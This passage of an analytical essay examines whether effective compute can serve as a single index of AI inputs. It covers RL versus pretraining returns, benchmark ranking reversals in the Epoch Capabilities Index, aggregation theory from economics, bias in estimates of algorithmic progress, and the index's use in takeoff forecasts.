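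Part of the rise at small budgets may be due to fine-tuning, which used a fixed number of tokens. For the 20-million-parameter model, this took about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a large part of a 10¹⁷ FLOP budget but a negligible part of a 10¹⁹ FLOP budget. Fine-tuning therefore holds down the other stages' shares when budgets are small. This effect matters much less for the rise from 20% to 28%, which happened at larger budgets.

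So the technology in this experiment is probably not homothetic, and the catching-up reply doesn't apply to it. But this matters little over the range tested. If the best share is 28% and the score is a weighted sum of logarithms, staying at 20% lowers the score only as much as cutting total compute by 2%. Shen and colleagues likewise found that the score hardly changes near the best split. A forecaster who assumes a constant share over one or two orders of magnitude would make bigger mistakes elsewhere. Nobody knows whether the best share keeps rising over the six or more orders of magnitude that separate these models from commercial ones. The best share also depends on the goal. Larger chess models, for example, gained almost nothing from RL when success meant solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts.

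### Does RL scale worse than pretraining?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in essays published in 2025 that RL makes much worse use of extra compute than pretraining does, partly because it gives the model less information. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, whereas RL with a pass-or-fail grader gives it at most one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. With a loss of 2.0, a token of text carries about 2.9 bits, so pretraining takes at least 2N FLOP per bit. An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 100,000N FLOP for at most one bit, which makes RL about 50,000 times less efficient by this measure.

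He also used published results to estimate the returns to RL compute. From OpenAI's charts for o1, he inferred that a given improvement takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute as of inference compute, the compute a finished model uses to think longer. Others had estimated that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as a 100-fold increase in training compute. He concluded that RL compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. The estimate combines results from different systems and tasks, so the exact figure deserves little confidence.

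Taken at face value, it is an exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute. If it held at every scale, performance would depend on P × R^(1/3), where P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute, and the best RL share would be a constant 25% of total compute. Raising RL compute from 3.75% of pretraining compute to a third of it would increase total compute by 28% and improve performance as much as doubling pretraining. A further tenfold increase in RL alone would more than triple total compute, for a gain only slightly larger than the first. So RL could have been an excellent use of compute while there was little of it, even if each tenfold increase brings poor returns. Those returns do imply that the rapid gains from catching up can't continue with such small increases in total compute, which was Ord's main point.

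One reply to the information argument is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from a page of text concerns names, dates and turns of phrase, whereas from a score on its own attempt it learns whether its method worked on a task someone cares about. The chess results support this reply. At the best split, the last FLOP of RL must improve performance as much as the last FLOP of pretraining, or moving compute between them would help. RL received a fifth or more of the compute at that split even though each puzzle returned only a pass or fail, which is a far larger share than a count of bits would suggest.

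When each RL attempt gets one score at the end, the compute per score rises in proportion to the attempt's length. Chess attempts had at most 3,072 tokens, but training a model to do a day's work as a programmer may take attempts of millions of tokens. In the 2025 version of their study, Tan and colleagues found that most of the larger models wrote longer answers as RL went on, so even a fixed set of problems can take more compute as training continues.

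The extra compute spent on longer attempts is not wasted. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but had a higher asymptote, and with enough compute it overtook the run with shorter attempts. Longer attempts also make it possible to train on tasks that no short attempt could complete. Graders that score intermediate steps would spread the feedback more evenly, though Khatri and colleagues leave them for future work. But longer attempts make RL compute harder to account for. If attempts grow longer every year, an RL FLOP from one year is a different input from an RL FLOP from the year before, with a lower return in short runs and a higher ceiling in long ones. Comparing them requires tracking the number of attempts and their length separately.

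## Does one index serve every capability?

A single index predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but model rankings differ between benchmarks too often for it to be exact. It is least reliable for converting RL into pretraining compute. The RL that produced the first reasoning models improved scores on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, and on others it made almost no difference. The size of the improvement also depends on how long the model may think before it answers.

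### Four scores can refute an index

One index can serve two benchmarks only if they have the same isoquants. Checking this directly would take many training runs, but published scores are sometimes enough to rule it out. Suppose scores on both benchmarks rise with some index h. If model X scores higher than model Y on the first benchmark, X must have the higher h, so X must also score higher on the second. If Y scores higher on the second, no such h exists, whether it is calculated from compute, data, algorithms or all three.

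Chance also produces reversals. When two models each score about 70%, a lead of two standard errors is about six points on a test with 500 questions and nine points on a test with 200. A reversal is good evidence of a real difference only if each model leads by that much on the test where it scores higher. Even then, an analyst who searches hundreds of pairs of models will find some reversals by luck. Developers also test models with different prompts and tools, which can change which model scores higher.

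A genuine reversal rules out an index of everything that went into the models, but a narrower index is still possible. If X and Y come from companies with different data, pretraining and RL compute might still combine into one number for any company that keeps its data fixed. Testing that would require two models that differ only in their pretraining and RL compute.

Anthropic's Claude series gives good evidence of ranking reversals among current models. Epoch AI calculates a general capability score for each model from about 40 benchmarks, and separate scores from only the software or only the mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude do better in software than their general score predicts, and worse in mathematics. Compared with an unspecialized rival that has the same general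 score, such a Claude model would therefore rank higher in software and lower in mathematics.

This reversal may be disappearing in mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have mathematics scores within one point of their general scores, a difference that is probably within the noise. For comparison, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the general score of OpenAI's o1 is nearly three points wide.

Reversals are common across the field. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The median correlation was 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. If the scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, about a quarter of all pairs of models change places between benchmarks in different categories, and about a fifth do so within a category. Since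 the two shares are close, noise and quirks of individual tests probably cause many of the reversals. But benchmarks agree more when the sample spans many years, because a model from 2019 scores lower than one from 2025 on almost any test.

### One number for 40 benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed that training compute produces a few underlying capabilities, which determine benchmark scores. They suggested that capabilities rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities. This resembles Solow's two-stage production, with capability in place of electricity, but a single index requires the first stage to produce only one capability. Early studies disagreed about how many capabilities there are. The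 *ADELE technical blog* cites two from 2023, one that found three factors behind language models' scores and one that found a single factor.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed one. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams.

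The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the general score mentioned above, uses the same formula. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. Between an ECI of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a programming benchmark, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both expected scores still rise with ECI, so the formula never predicts a reversal in how models rank, and every reversal in the data counts as an error.

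Those errors are moderate. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and it explained 86% of the variance. Part of that 86% reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Within individual benchmarks, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variance for those with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40.

Two other checks support the index. When the team dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated growth of frontier capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the original 0.55. Capability also predicted a measure from outside the sample, the length of software tasks a model can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. It explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, explained 75%.

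The errors that remain after fitting one dimension are partly systematic. The formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham examined this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variance. The first component had positive weights on the benchmarks that dominated it and accounted for about half the variance. The second, which was only borderline significant, was higher for models that are good at operating software but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were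 all Claude models.

More dimensions may improve predictions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one and predicts left-out scores much better than a single index does. But its test-takers include people, many of whom find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so we can't use the improvement to judge how badly one dimension fits AI models alone. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and four of the ten runs converged to a different solution from the rest.

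### From capability to compute

Epoch AI calculates the ECI from scores alone, without assuming anything about training. To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues added a second equation:

C = k × log F + b.

F is training FLOP, k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which has a single recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

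The result depends heavily on which family is used as the reference. The last column below converts the 1.05-unit difference in capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5 into compute.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute equivalent of GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | about 340 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | about 190 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | about 6,300 times |

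The capability scores are the same in all three rows. This uncertainty about compute comes from the reference recipe's curve, so even a perfect one-dimensional fit would not remove it.

The equation also assumes that k never changes, so better recipes act as constant multipliers. Ho, Denain and colleagues had too few models to test this. When they tracked how quickly the compute needed for a given capability fell, the yearly reduction ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold depending on the capability level. Each estimate came from at most 12 models, though, so the spread could be mostly noise. b also includes everything not counted in training FLOP, such as better data and, for reasoning models, longer thinking.

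### A common factor without a common exchange rate

Scores can share a strong common factor even when inputs trade off at different rates in each score. In the earlier example, pretraining compute (P) and RL compute (R) give scores of P² × R in general knowledge and P × R² in mathematics, so the exchange rate between P and R differs by a factor of four across the two scores.

Suppose that in a sample of models, overall compute, √(P × R), typically differs from its average by a factor of ten, and the ratio of P to R by a factor of four. If the two variations are unrelated, the logarithms of the two scores have a correlation of 0.98, and a single factor accounts for 99% of their variance. That factor mostly measures overall compute. All the evidence about exchange rates is in the remaining 1%, which most analysts would dismiss as noise.

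Burnham describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. He takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

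Reasoning models offer another test. Since they appeared in September 2024, the frontier of the ECI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If RL raised every capability through one index, progress should have sped up on every benchmark that still has room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on a newer version of WeirdML. It suggests that recent RL has not focused on that benchmark's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. The WeirdML result is suggestive at best, because there was only about a year of earlier data to compare against.

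The domain-specific scores can't settle whether one index serves every capability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method makes every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the scores would not show a difference in long-run growth between mathematics and software.

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as those needed to find better training algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the economy. They think broad capabilities may respond less to algorithmic efficiency. A single index fails if extra compute still improves broad capabilities when better algorithms do not. A shared index could still work if broad capabilities also responded less to training compute, in the same proportion.

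### What reasoning training is worth

The most direct evidence on exchange rates comes from comparing a reasoning model with the model it probably started from, as Anson Ho and Arden Berg did in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). For OpenAI's models, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores and used it to find the compute corresponding to the reasoning model's score. They divided that figure by the starting model's compute to get the compute-equivalent gain.

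o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. The gains for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models across three science and mathematics benchmarks were mostly between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

Ho and Berg think that reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute. On a benchmark with a gain of 9, this extra compute was worth eight times the starting model's budget, so each extra FLOP replaced at least 40 pretraining FLOP. On a benchmark with a gain of 1, it replaced none. Any single rate for converting RL compute into pretraining compute would be badly wrong on at least one of these benchmarks.

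Gains also differ between tests that seem similar. With a large thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times more on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition, than on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, another set of competition problems, while Claude gained more on MATH. If this difference between developers is real, even a separate conversion rate for each benchmark would not be enough, because the rate would also depend on the developer's models and methods.

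Reasoning hardly improved scores on GeoBench and a test of creative writing, but only about 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no gain. On most of the others, scores rose by more than five percentage points. Ho and Berg warn that benchmarks tend to have easily checked answers, and reasoning training helps most on such tasks, so the share of real work with little or no gain could be much higher.

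The figures are rough because the curves rest on few models and ignore other improvements in pretraining, and because outsiders have to guess which model each reasoning model started from. A large gain may also correspond to a pretraining run that would need more text than exists. These problems make the central estimate of 10 doubtful, but they would not easily explain why the same models improve so much in mathematics and so little at identifying where photographs were taken.

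### Thinking time changes the exchange rate

Reasoning models use their extra inference compute after training, so it is outside the group of inputs that effective compute combines. Leontief's condition therefore requires the exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute to be the same however much inference compute the model uses.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes it possible to check this, because users can set how long it thinks. Ho and Berg found that its gain tended to rise with the thinking budget. They attributed roughly half its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to extended thinking. With a total gain of 10, the gain without extended thinking would be about 3.2. If training compute rose by at most 20%, each extra training FLOP would then be worth at least 11 pretraining FLOP without extended thinking and at least 45 with it.

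That comparison still understates the change, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking. A later analysis plotted both models' scores against the number of tokens they wrote. The reasoning model's scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number, and the older model was only slightly below the line. The table shows the improvement over the older model, in percentage points.

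| Benchmark | With answers as long as the older model's | With the longest thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 34 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 24 |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 49 |

Scores on each of the three benchmarks rise with pretraining compute, so a larger improvement corresponds to a larger increase in that compute. The reasoning training improves all three scores much more when the model has time to think. GPQA Diamond improves the most of the three when answers are short, but the least when thinking is long.

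The older model's score is the same in both columns, which probably exaggerates the difference. Its users could also spend more inference compute, for example by generating many answers and taking the most common one. But this would remove the difference only if the older model gained as much from extra inference as the reasoning model does, and models learn to use long reasoning well largely through RL.

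One remedy is to calculate a separate index for each thinking budget. The four-axis model moves in this direction by treating each thinking setting as a separate test-taker. Its developers say that Epoch AI publishes one ECI value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark. Two models with the same ECI may therefore need very different amounts of compute to answer a question. An analyst who converts the ECI's 14 points a year into effective training compute also counts gains from extra thinking as progress in training, even though that thinking uses compute every time the model is used.

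## Why can an index fit past models and still fail, and how can it be tested?

Even a flawed index can fit past models well, because developers increased compute, data and the quality of their training recipes at the same time. When inputs rise together, almost any weighted combination of them tracks performance, including combinations that predict performance badly once the proportions change. To test an index, researchers need models trained with unusual proportions of inputs, which commercial developers have little reason to produce.

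### Inputs whose relative prices stay fixed

One way to merge inputs requires no assumptions about the technology. Brown takes it from a 1946 book by the economist John Hicks. If the prices of several goods always stay in the same ratio, an analyst can treat the goods as a single composite commodity. Its quantity is their total value at fixed prices.

To see why, suppose a developer spends V on pretraining compute (P) and RL compute (R) at constant prices, has data D, and chooses the mix that performs best. Let

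G(V, D) = the highest F(P, R, D) that V can buy.

This definition works for any F, so V can stand in for P and R even where weak separability fails. For example, the rule P + R × D has no index of P and R. But if both kinds of compute cost 1 per unit, the developer buys only pretraining when D is below 1 and only RL when D is above 1. Performance is then V times the larger of 1 and D, so spending is a perfect index as long as relative prices stay fixed. With D at 2, spending 100 gives a score of 200. If the price of RL compute then rises to 4, the developer switches to pretraining, and the same spending gives a score of only 100.

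An hour of chip time costs about the same in pretraining and RL, so chip-hours, unlike FLOP, are a reasonable composite for developers who choose the best split between the two. Brown lists other reasons prices can move together, including government policy, long-run competition within an industry and balanced economy-wide growth. He thinks small departures from fixed relative prices do less harm than departures from the conditions on technology.

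Hicks's theorem can justify using total training compute, T, but not the product A × T, because a better algorithm has no price per unit and a new recipe changes the function G itself.

### Inputs that move in step

A simpler case is a fixed ratio between inputs, which requires no assumption about prices or good decisions. If RL compute is always a quarter of pretraining compute, F(P, R, D) equals F(P, P/4, D), which depends only on P and D. The indexes P, P + R and √(P × R) are then constant multiples of one another, so no data could show that one is better than the others.

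Steady growth at different rates causes the same problem. Suppose compute (C) and data (D) both start at 1, and compute quadruples every year while data doubles. The table compares three rules for how performance depends on them.

| Rule | Yearly growth while both inputs rise | Growth next year if only compute quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4 times | 4 times |
| √C × D | 4 times | 2 times |
| The smaller of C and D² | 4 times | none |

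All three rules fit past models perfectly. Under the last rule, extra compute doesn't help without extra data, yet an analyst who used compute alone would have made no errors on those models.

The history of language models is less regular than this, but companies that could afford more chips also tended to collect more text and adopt newer methods. Any index that gives positive weight to inputs that were growing should therefore fit those years closely.

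### Simulated economies

Economists tested how misleading a good fit can be by simulating economies that they knew had no aggregate production function. *On Accounting Identities, Simulation Experiments and Aggregate Production Functions* (Felipe and McCombie, 2009) describes the first such experiment, which Franklin Fisher published in 1971. Fisher gave each simulated firm a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is a product of powers of capital and labour. He generated 20 years of data, added up the firms' figures and fitted a single function to the totals. Although his measure of total capital violated the aggregation conditions, the function fitted remarkably well and predicted wages accurately, which evidently surprised him.

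Fisher, Solow and Kearl (1977), in *Aggregate Production Functions*, extended the experiments to CES functions, which allow other elasticities of substitution. According to Brown, who discusses a 1974 version, a fitted Cobb-Douglas function predicted wages well whenever labour's share of income was roughly constant. The CES results were harder to generalize. Changes in the mix of firms could seriously distort the estimated elasticity of substitution, although the wage and production equations together still tracked output and prices closely. A close fit with a distorted elasticity is worrying for anyone forecasting AI, because the elasticity determines what happens when one input grows without the others.

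All the simulated firms had constant returns to scale, so the experiments covered a special class of economies. Brown concludes that aggregate functions can work in special cases, but that without a list of those cases nobody knows when to trust the functions.

Felipe and McCombie think the good fits have a more basic cause. National accounts define the value of output as profits plus wages. If the two shares stay constant and wages grow steadily, algebra turns this definition into a Cobb-Douglas function with a time trend. The function then fits whether or not it describes any technology. A more flexible time trend can fix a poor fit.

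This criticism applies only partly to AI, because researchers measure inputs in FLOP and tokens and output as prediction error, rather than measuring everything in money. But if an analyst calculates algorithmic efficiency, A, as whatever progress T does not explain, the result is a similar identity, and A × T will fit past performance regardless of how the inputs actually combine.

### Is an approximation good enough?

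Jesus Felipe and Fisher surveyed the conditions for aggregation in 2003 and considered them so restrictive that real economies could not be expected to meet them. Felipe and McCombie cite Fisher's stronger verdict that an aggregate production function cannot be said to exist even as an approximation. Brown quotes Fisher's reason, that some differences between technologies are nothing like a constant multiplier of capital.

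Most economists kept using aggregate functions anyway. In *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, Baqaee and Farhi (2018) say that critics exposed the function as a fiction but offered no practical replacement. The simple version needed little data and had only one or two free parameters. Baqaee and Farhi recommend keeping as many separate inputs as necessary, since detailed data and computing power have become cheap.

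The best defence of the simple version is that it only has to work within the range of past data. A CES function shows how good this defence can be. Let x and y be two inputs, scaled so that both equal 1 at a typical past model. For equal weights and an elasticity of one half, performance is

2 ÷ (1/x + 1/y).

An analyst who uses √(x × y) instead assumes an elasticity of one. The two formulas give the same result when x equals y. When one input is twice the other, the analyst's figure is only 6% too high, which is easy to miss in noisy data. When one is 100 times the other, it is too high by a factor of five.

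*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of computer vision, makes the same argument about compute and algorithms. It says the two are probably complements to some degree, but noticeably so only at extreme ratios. It also acknowledges that its model assumes substitution, because the data contain too few unusual examples to infer it.

The defence is sound for estimating the performance of a model that is missing from the data but comes from a year the data covers. It doesn't help a forecaster who expects compute to outgrow text, or RL to outgrow pretraining, because future models would then combine inputs in proportions that past models did not have.

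### Date, compute and recipe rise together

The same problem affects estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Suppose log performance is a × log T + b × t, where t is the year, a is the return to compute and b is the yearly contribution of better algorithms. If log T grows by c every year, log performance grows by a × c + b every year. Any values of a and b that give the same yearly growth fit equally well, so we can't tell from the data how much of the progress came from algorithms.

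Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers improved their algorithms while scaling up, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. They add that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of evaluating models over the years, which would look like progress too.

Comparing large and small models from the same year holds the date fixed. But Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the comparison works only if the better algorithms are not concentrated among the larger or smaller models. This condition may fail because developers know something about their algorithms before they decide how much to spend.

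He analyses a simplified version of the law, in which only data (D) limits performance:

ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε.

L is the loss, and ε is how much better a developer's algorithms are than usual for that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β. Nobody observes ε, so an analyst must omit it. If developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, the analyst overestimates the effect of data and underestimates progress. If developers with good algorithms use less data because they can already beat their rivals, the analyst makes the opposite mistake.

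Whitfill simulated the effect using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample. With true progress set at 45% a year, the method's estimate was 16.5% when data and algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed algorithms vary within a year.

He also gives a reason to think the error overstates progress. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04 from historical data. If selection explains the difference, the historical β is too small, and dividing by it overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. The compute needed for a given loss would then halve roughly every six years instead of every 8.4 months, and the 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023 would shrink to about threefold. In an essay for Epoch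 AI, Anson Ho, who led the original study, calls this potentially quite a devastating rebuttal.

The full correction is probably too large, and Whitfill describes it as a first pass. A threefold gain is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. According to the Epoch AI essay, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM in those experiments was 6.3-fold with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, both tiny budgets. Whitfill's formulas give another reason for doubt. Selection strong enough to pull β from 0.37 down to 0.04 would also inflate β_year, making the measured rate of progress at least eight times the growth rate of training data (both in logarithms), however slow true progress was. Ho and colleagues' estimate could satisfy this only if datasets had grown by less than about 13% a year, and they grew much faster. The two studies' values of β could also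 differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their sample.

Even so, after this critique, we can't be confident that the historical rate is right to within a factor of two or three. Whitfill suggests assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding an event that changed how much compute developers used without changing their algorithms. Experiments are more promising, because an event such as a delayed chip shipment may also push developers to work harder on efficiency, which would change their algorithms.

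### Two grids with the same history

A useful experiment is to train models with every combination of a few recipes and budgets, including combinations no company would pay for. The invented grids below show four recipes, each combining an old or new algorithm with old or new text, at budgets from 1 to 16 units of compute. The numbers are losses on the same held-out text, so lower is better. The following grid passes every check.

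| Recipe | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old algorithms, old text | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.81 | 2.73 | 2.66 |
| New algorithms, old text | 2.90 | 2.81 | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Old algorithms, new text | 2.81 | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| New algorithms, new text | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.59 | 2.53 | 2.48 |

This one fails all of them.

| Recipe | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
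| Old algorithms, old text | 3.00 | 2.94 | 2.90 | 2.87 | 2.85 |
| New algorithms, old text | 3.03 | 2.85 | 2.73 | 2.64 | 2.58 |
| Old algorithms, new text | 2.85 | 2.80 | 2.77 | 2.75 | 2.73 |
| New algorithms, new text | 2.85 | 2.71 | 2.60 | 2.53 | 2.48 |

Suppose companies trained only three of these models. The first used old algorithms and old text with 1 unit of compute, the second used new algorithms and old text with 4 units, and the third used new algorithms and new text with 16 units. Their losses are 3.00, 2.73 and 2.48 in both grids. An index that counts the new algorithms as doubling compute and the new text as quadrupling it fits all three losses exactly, whichever grid is true.

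**Horizontal shifts.** In the passing grid, the new algorithms reach a loss of 2.81 with 2 units instead of 4, and 2.66 with 8 instead of 16, a gain of 2 both times. In the failing grid, the new algorithms are slightly worse at a budget of 1, but they reach 2.85 with 2 units instead of 16, a gain of 8.

One test is whether the separate gains multiply to give the joint gain. In the passing grid, the separate gains are 2 for algorithms and 4 for text, and the joint gain is 8, since the combined recipe reaches a loss of 2.73 with 1 unit instead of 8. In the failing grid, at a loss of 2.85, the separate gains are 8 and 16, but the joint gain is only 16 rather than their product, 128. Real experiments with architectures and with text have found smaller shortfalls of the same kind.

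One way to test an index is to change the reference recipe. In the passing grid, a model with a loss of 2.66 has four times the effective compute of a model with a loss of 2.81, whichever of the first three rows is the reference. In the failing grid, the ratio for a model with a loss of 2.73 relative to one with a loss of 2.85 depends on the reference. It is 2 with new algorithms on old text, 16 with old algorithms on new text, and undefined with old algorithms on old text.

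**Asymptotes.** In the passing grid, each doubling of compute removes 10% of the loss above 2.00, so all four recipes approach 2.00. The formulas behind the failing grid level off at 2.80 for the old algorithms on old text and 2.36 for the new algorithms on new text. Researchers can't see an asymptote directly, but they can fit one shared value, then a separate value for each recipe, and check whether the separate values better predict the loss of larger held-out runs. This is the least reliable check because it depends on extrapolation.

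**Unusual proportions.** Researchers should write down what the index predicts for the other models before training them. The index fitted to the three historical models predicts a loss of 2.66 for old algorithms and old text with 16 units. This matches the passing grid, but the loss in the failing grid is 2.85. For new algorithms and new text with 1 unit, the index predicts 2.73, and the loss in the failing grid is again 2.85. A real experiment should also vary proportions that these grids leave out, such as tokens per parameter, passes over the text and the share of compute used for RL.

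The last check deserves the most weight because it is the closest to a forecast. The other checks help explain why a prediction failed. An index meant for several capabilities has to pass the checks for each capability with the same multipliers.

Each cell also needs repeated runs, because where the loss curve is flat, a small error in loss becomes a large error in the equivalent budget. In the failing grid, the equivalent budget for old algorithms and old text is 16 at a loss of 2.85, but it falls to about 11 if the loss is 0.01 higher and rises to about 25 if the loss is 0.01 lower. The budgets should also span several orders of magnitude. A gain that grows as the 0.1th power of compute increases by only a third over a 16-fold range of compute, but fourfold over a millionfold range. A grid that passes supports the index only for the budgets and proportions it contains.

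### Testing purchases instead of models

Researchers who can't train models could, in principle, use tests that the economist Hal Varian developed in the early 1980s. The tests are nonparametric, which means they don't assume a formula for the production function. They check whether a buyer's choices are consistent with minimizing cost, and whether those choices are still consistent with it if some inputs form a separable group.

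Suppose a unit of pretraining compute costs 1 and a unit of RL compute costs 4 in one year, and a developer buys 20 units of each for 100. It could have bought 60 units of pretraining and 5 of RL for 80. If an index of the two exists and the developer minimizes cost, the mix of 20 and 20 must have the higher index. The next year the prices are reversed, and the developer buys the mix of 60 and 5 for 245, although the mix of 20 and 20 would have cost 100. Now the mix of 60 and 5 must have the higher index. No index can satisfy both conditions. Perhaps the developer had plenty of graded tasks in the first year and few in the second, so the value of RL depended on an input outside the index.

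The full test for separability requires avoiding such contradictions, and it also requires that some quantities and prices exist for the group as a whole that make the developer's choices between compute and other inputs consistent with minimizing cost.

For AI, the tests would need the quantities of pretraining compute, RL compute, text and graded tasks that each developer bought, the prices it paid, and the performance it obtained, over several periods. Companies do not publish these figures, and algorithms have no unit price. Relative prices would also have to change between periods. If pretraining and RL compute always cost the same per chip-hour, a developer's choices between them cannot contradict each other in this way, and the data would pass the tests whether or not a separable index exists.

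## What goes wrong in forecasts and rules when the index is used outside its conditions?

The most serious error is to credit better software with gains that came partly from more hardware. This matters most for forecasts of rapid AI self-improvement, many of which assume that algorithms improve quickly while compute stays fixed. Rules with compute thresholds face a related problem, because whoever writes them has to decide which inputs count and how to convert one into another.

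### Where takeoff models use the index

In 2023, Davidson used effective compute to measure the gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. In a simple version without AI help, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so crossing the gap takes eight years. When AI speeds up research and the economy, crossing it takes five years in his best-guess simulation, and the median across many sets of assumptions is about three.

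He multiplies software by physical compute, so a developer can cross the gap with 100 times more compute and 100 times better software, or with the same compute and 10,000 times better software. The second route matters most for his guess that superintelligence would follow full automation in less than a year. He expects AI to multiply software research more than tenfold by then, and physical compute couldn't grow nearly as fast.

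The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the effective compute needed to fully automate coding by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Its developers say it implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. One of them put his own median date more than a year later than the model's, partly because data might become a bottleneck.

They also test what happens when compute is fixed and AI improves only in research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. With median assumptions, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. They model taste as a function of effective compute, which assumes that better algorithms improve taste as much as an equivalent increase in training compute would.

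Cunningham and colleagues make the same assumption in a form that is easier to check. In their model, AI progress can keep accelerating without extra compute or people if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in capability
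- the percentage increase in capability from a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency.

They set the first number at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5 because they define capability as the exponential of the ECI, and ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 ECI points. For the product of the three to exceed 1, the second number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

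They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per ECI point. They calculated this by spreading a fourfold productivity gain, reported by Anthropic staff, over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but also that the effect of each point is rising.

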